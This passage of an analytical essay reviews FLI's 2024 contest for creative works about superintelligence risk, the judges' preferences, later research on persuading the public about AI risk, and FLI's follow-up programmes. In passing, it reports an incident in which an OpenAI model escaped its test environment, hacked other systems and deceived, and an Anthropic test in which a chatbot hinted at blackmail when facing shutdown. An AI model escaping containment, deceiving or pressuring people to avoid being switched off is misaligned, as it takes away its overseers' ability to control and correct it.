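The difference between stories and explanations is more suggestive. Leaving out the games, four of five works of fiction won prizes, compared with two of six explainers. "Writing Doom", the magazine covers, "The Great Plan" and "ZARA MARS" won by putting the argument into an invented situation, while "Beyond Control" was the only work of fiction that didn't win. The winning explainers were the videos by Dr Waku and by Koh and Gupta, and the other four were the videos among the honourable mentions. A result at least this favourable to fiction would happen by chance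 about 18% of the time, and some works are hard to classify, since Castro and Bradley also used imagined scenarios. The pattern is therefore only a reasonable hint for someone planning a similar work.

Large teams did not have an obvious advantage either. Effct, with six members, won a prize, but Seven Sardines, with seven, did not. FLI had called for teams, yet seven of the 13 works were credited to a single maker, not counting Bengio. These credits can understate how many people were involved, as "Writing Doom" also needed a cast.

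### Length and the judges' tastes

The most frequent complaint about the videos was that they were too long. Erkers wanted Bradley's film, which lasts more than 34 minutes, cut to between seven and 12, and Liang suggested 10 to 15. Altmann wanted to divide the 80-minute "Lethal Intelligence Guide" into a series.

But length alone doesn't explain the results. The grand prize film runs for 27 minutes, about twice as long as Erkers and Liang recommended to Bradley, while the nine-minute video by Raffloer and Reslink won nothing. Altmann also suggested short videos to Dr Waku, who won a prize anyway. Altmann's comment that the "Lethal Intelligence Guide" was too long "for the style of animation and voice over work" is probably a better explanation. Actors who argue and make jokes can hold people's attention longer than a narrator can.

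Judges may also be less patient than ordinary viewers. They had more than 180 entries to assess between them, and a long video left less time for the others. YouTube viewers don't have that workload, although they can leave at any moment and a judge is supposed to keep watching.

Erkers and Liang might have thought that "Writing Doom" was too long as well, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published comments on it only from Altmann and Pires. Other entries are also hard to compare, because the published comments on them come from different people. All four of Liang's comments and four of Erkers's five are about honourable mentions, while all three of Pires's are about winners. Six of the seven honourable mentions received some criticism, compared with two of the six winners, but the difference may partly come from whose comments FLI chose.

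It is similarly hard to tell whether the judges as a group preferred hopeful entries, because most of the evidence comes from Erkers, who directs a programme called Existential Hope. Erkers praised the constructive ending of Koh and Gupta's video, the hopeful ending of "Beyond Control", and Raffloer and Reslink's attention to benefits as well as risks. Liang's remark about the balanced debate in "Beyond Control" gives some support for a wider preference.

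FLI also shortened many of the comments, and they don't always match the results. "Beyond Control" won no money although its published comments were all positive, while "ZARA MARS" won $10,000 despite Pires's complaints. Seven judges whose opinions FLI didn't publish also voted on each work, and their votes may have decided both results. No published comment names a specific scientific error in any of the 13 works. The works may contain no such errors, the judges, who were mostly communicators, may have missed them, or FLI may have left those remarks out.

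The contest page shows 13 of more than 180 entries, about 7%, and FLI did not say how many of the rest were videos, games or stories. Video makes up 62% of the works on the page, counting "The Great Plan", but it is unclear whether video did better than other media. Videos were less likely than other entries to reach the page if they made up 80% of all entries, and much more likely if they made up 40%.

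## What later research and FLI's next projects add

FLI's contest was based on the assumption that people who know little about superintelligence will take the risk seriously once someone explains it vividly. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, mostly since the contest, using headlines, articles, short stories, a public talk and campaign messages. Nobody appears to have run an experiment with a film or comic about superintelligence, so the results apply only indirectly to the winning works.

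### Whether a warning changes beliefs

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points. In the third, which used a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

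That effect is small, but it came from only five headlines. A 27-minute film can address objections that a headline can't, although it also gives doubtful viewers more to disagree with.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. If it did, a successful contest like FLI's could do damage by drawing attention away from those harms. They found no consistent evidence of such distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result was borderline significant, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

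Longer texts can change some beliefs without clearly changing others. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about humans losing control of AI, which was FLI's main concern, did not clearly change in either direction. The researchers asked different questions on that topic before and after reading, which makes a small change harder to detect.

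The other 718 participants read neutral articles that described AI in either human or mechanical terms, and the wording made little or no difference to their opinions. So a scriptwriter who writes that a machine "wants" something probably doesn't sway an audience by that word alone.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The event lasted about an hour and included the most thorough explanation in any of these studies. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, answered Greg Kestin's questions and counterarguments for 35, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event.

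They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if its developers went largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds like more than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose by about six points, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Newcomers moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
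|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is the best evidence for FLI's assumption, but it comes from 15 people. The table omits one other person, who had never heard the arguments, because one response is too few for a row. They had all chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and the audience's median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. People who have just heard a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. People who click on "Writing Doom" also choose to watch it, but that takes much less commitment than spending an evening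 at a lecture.

### Stories, victims and the reader's own life

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the closest thing to a test of fiction, a study Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. In the study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed a single victim, and the others described the same problems with statistics. Every story increased concern, but those with a victim increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future.

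That is encouraging for fiction writers, since an invented victim worked at least as well as real ones. But the topics the team listed were misuse and malfunction, which are easier to picture than a superintelligence with its own goals. The result also points to a gap in "Writing Doom", where millions of people starve in Max's chess example but the audience never meets any of them.

Ward's team measured concern but not understanding. A commenter on the post objected that concern is a poor target unless people also come to understand something true. The post itself acknowledged that vivid portrayals can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done with nuclear power. These are good reasons for a contest to judge accuracy as well as impact.

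Games and other interactive works could make a risk feel closer by placing the audience in the scenario. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story in which a policy failure affects their own lives. They tested it with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding and with 894 on a cyberattack against satellites. Writing a personal story made the issue feel closer than reading a fixed story by an expert, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Support for the relevant policies rose by 0.16 standard deviations in the first and 0.54 in the second, so making a risk feel closer does not always have much effect on what people want done about it.

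Neither topic was AI risk, and the fixed stories differed from the personalised ones in more than personalisation. The fixed story on science funding was about a girl cured of cancer, while participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist. A game can also be interactive without being personal. In "Ctrl+Cmd", the player runs a technology company, which very few players do in real life.

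### From belief to action

People can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last.

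The method produces a ranking, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Three sentences also cover little of what could be said about extinction, and even less of what a film could do with the subject. One badly received message pulled down the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in their summary that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it ranked last or second last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, roughly the readers Backlund and Sfez had in mind for "Beyond Control".

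Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who communicate AI risk, so they have a professional interest in which strategy wins. But they share FLI's concern about catastrophe, and hope that public anger about jobs and children will produce safety testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce that risk. They admit that it might produce only parental controls and content warnings.

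Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction fails as a message because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that no experiments have directly tested these explanations for AI. One apparent exception is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with moving public opinion. They argue that its audience knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people remembered bombed cities. Films about AI have instead shown killer robots and charismatic heroes, which they think makes a takeover seem like a matter for superheroes. Shepherd's characters spend much of "Writing Doom" arguing their way out of that expectation.

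A British trial produced a similar result for extinction. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the research organisation Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The lab had proposed in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, on Manifund, to record actions as well as intentions, and over a quarter of participants signed a real petition. Extinction came last in both studies, despite their different methods and countries, but their results for jobs differed.

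The post adds that the campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The post also cites a counterexample in which a three-person team at ControlAI used the extinction argument to win public support for AI safety measures from more than a hundred British parliamentarians. The argument may work well with people whose job is to think about national risks, even if it does badly with the public.

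Campaigners may be able to address both present harms and catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing a recent incident, and only then raising catastrophe and regulation. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. Engagious held two rounds with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026.

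In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced them with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. The new script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*.

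Engagious changed several parts of the script at once and published no participant numbers, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Still, the result suggests that a film made now could open with a real event. Entrants in 2024 had to rely much more on analogies and thought experiments.

### The Keep the Future Human contest

FLI opened its next creative contest in September 2025. Entrants had to engage with "Keep The Future Human", an essay in which Anthony Aguirre argues against developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. FLI's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reports more than 300 entries and over $100,000 for 24 winners: five grand prizes, ten runners-up and nine special prizes. At the advertised amounts of $10,000, $5,000 and $2,500 respectively, the total would be $122,500.

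The new rules put more weight on reaching an audience and motivating it to act. The Keep The Future Human page listed motivating "action in the real world" among the contest's goals, and the judges considered how each entrant planned to reach an audience. Strong plans could earn a further $500 or more for promotion. No entry could take longer than 20 minutes to enjoy, a limit that would have excluded "Writing Doom".

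Scientific accuracy, one of the three criteria in 2024, was no longer a separate criterion. Aguirre, who wrote the essay, judged the entries with FLI colleagues, so he helped decide who had understood it. The objection that FLI was commissioning advocacy is harder to answer here than in 2024, when entrants at least started from a question.

Three of the five grand prizes went to games or interactive works, although neither of the games on the 2024 page had won money:

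- **"The AI After Tomorrow"**, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, is a board game in which two players cooperate to find four ways of containing AGI before six disasters occur.
- **"The Alignment Game"**, by Radina Kraeva, puts the player in charge of AI policy for seven decisions that lead to one of six futures.
- **"The Choice Before Us"**, by Nick Shapiro, has the player run an AI start-up whose breakthroughs push it towards AGI.

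The other two were Vaibhav Jain's short story "The Button", about a researcher who is helping to build AGI and is terrified of succeeding, and an animated explainer by Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder. FLI has not explained the change, which may reflect better games, a different mix of entries or different judges.

### Paying creators who already have an audience

FLI also began to fund creators directly in 2025. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* supports videos, newsletters, podcasts and social media accounts, and favours people who already have a following and will cover AI safety regularly. Creators must disclose the funding. In September 2026 FLI gave priority to three topics: the race to replace people, recent harms and incidents, and loss of control. Loss of control is close to the 2024 brief, while the other two are nearer to what Engagious recommends.

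By April 2026 the accelerator had funded 30 projects, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, and FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month. That monthly amount is more than the total prize money in the 2024 contest.

ControlAI's experience shows the appeal of working with creators who already have an audience. The videos on its own YouTube channel received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. Without knowing the fees, we can't tell which approach is cheaper per view.

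A prize also let FLI see the finished work before paying for it, and an open call can find people no grant officer would have thought of. "Writing Doom" has passed a million views, so a prizewinning work can reach a large audience, but one success isn't enough to show how such works usually do. When a work fails, the loss falls on the entrant in a contest rather than on a funder who paid in advance. More than 160 entries to the 2024 contest earned their makers neither money nor a place on FLI's page.

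Creators who depend on views also have reasons to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the Inquirer about his video on an Anthropic test in which a chatbot hinted at blackmail when it faced being switched off. The video did badly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. A contest judge can mark down a title like that even if it attracts viewers.

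### Objections to the campaigns

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has since launched an AI super PAC (a political spending group), blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative views of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI was among the industry figures who linked incendiary rhetoric to a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home. Both men have an interest in weaker opposition to the industry, but the concern about violence isn't unreasonable. Some people who believe a company is about to kill everyone may feel extreme measures are justified.

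Merve Hickok, who leads the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, objects that money for the opposing camps has polarised the field and weakened policy responses when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that readers can worry about both kinds of harm, but this only partly answers her objection because legislatures have limited time and funders have limited budgets.

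The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. They think people who make these claims overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. Experts who believe this will think a more persuasive film misleads people more effectively.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, has almost the opposite worry, that many people in AI safety are too friendly with the companies to propose solutions that would hurt them. Green took ControlAI's sponsorship while leaning towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Green has interviewed both critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so viewers can hear the case against the sponsor's message from the same person who promotes it. FLI's contests did not require entrants to present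 both sides.
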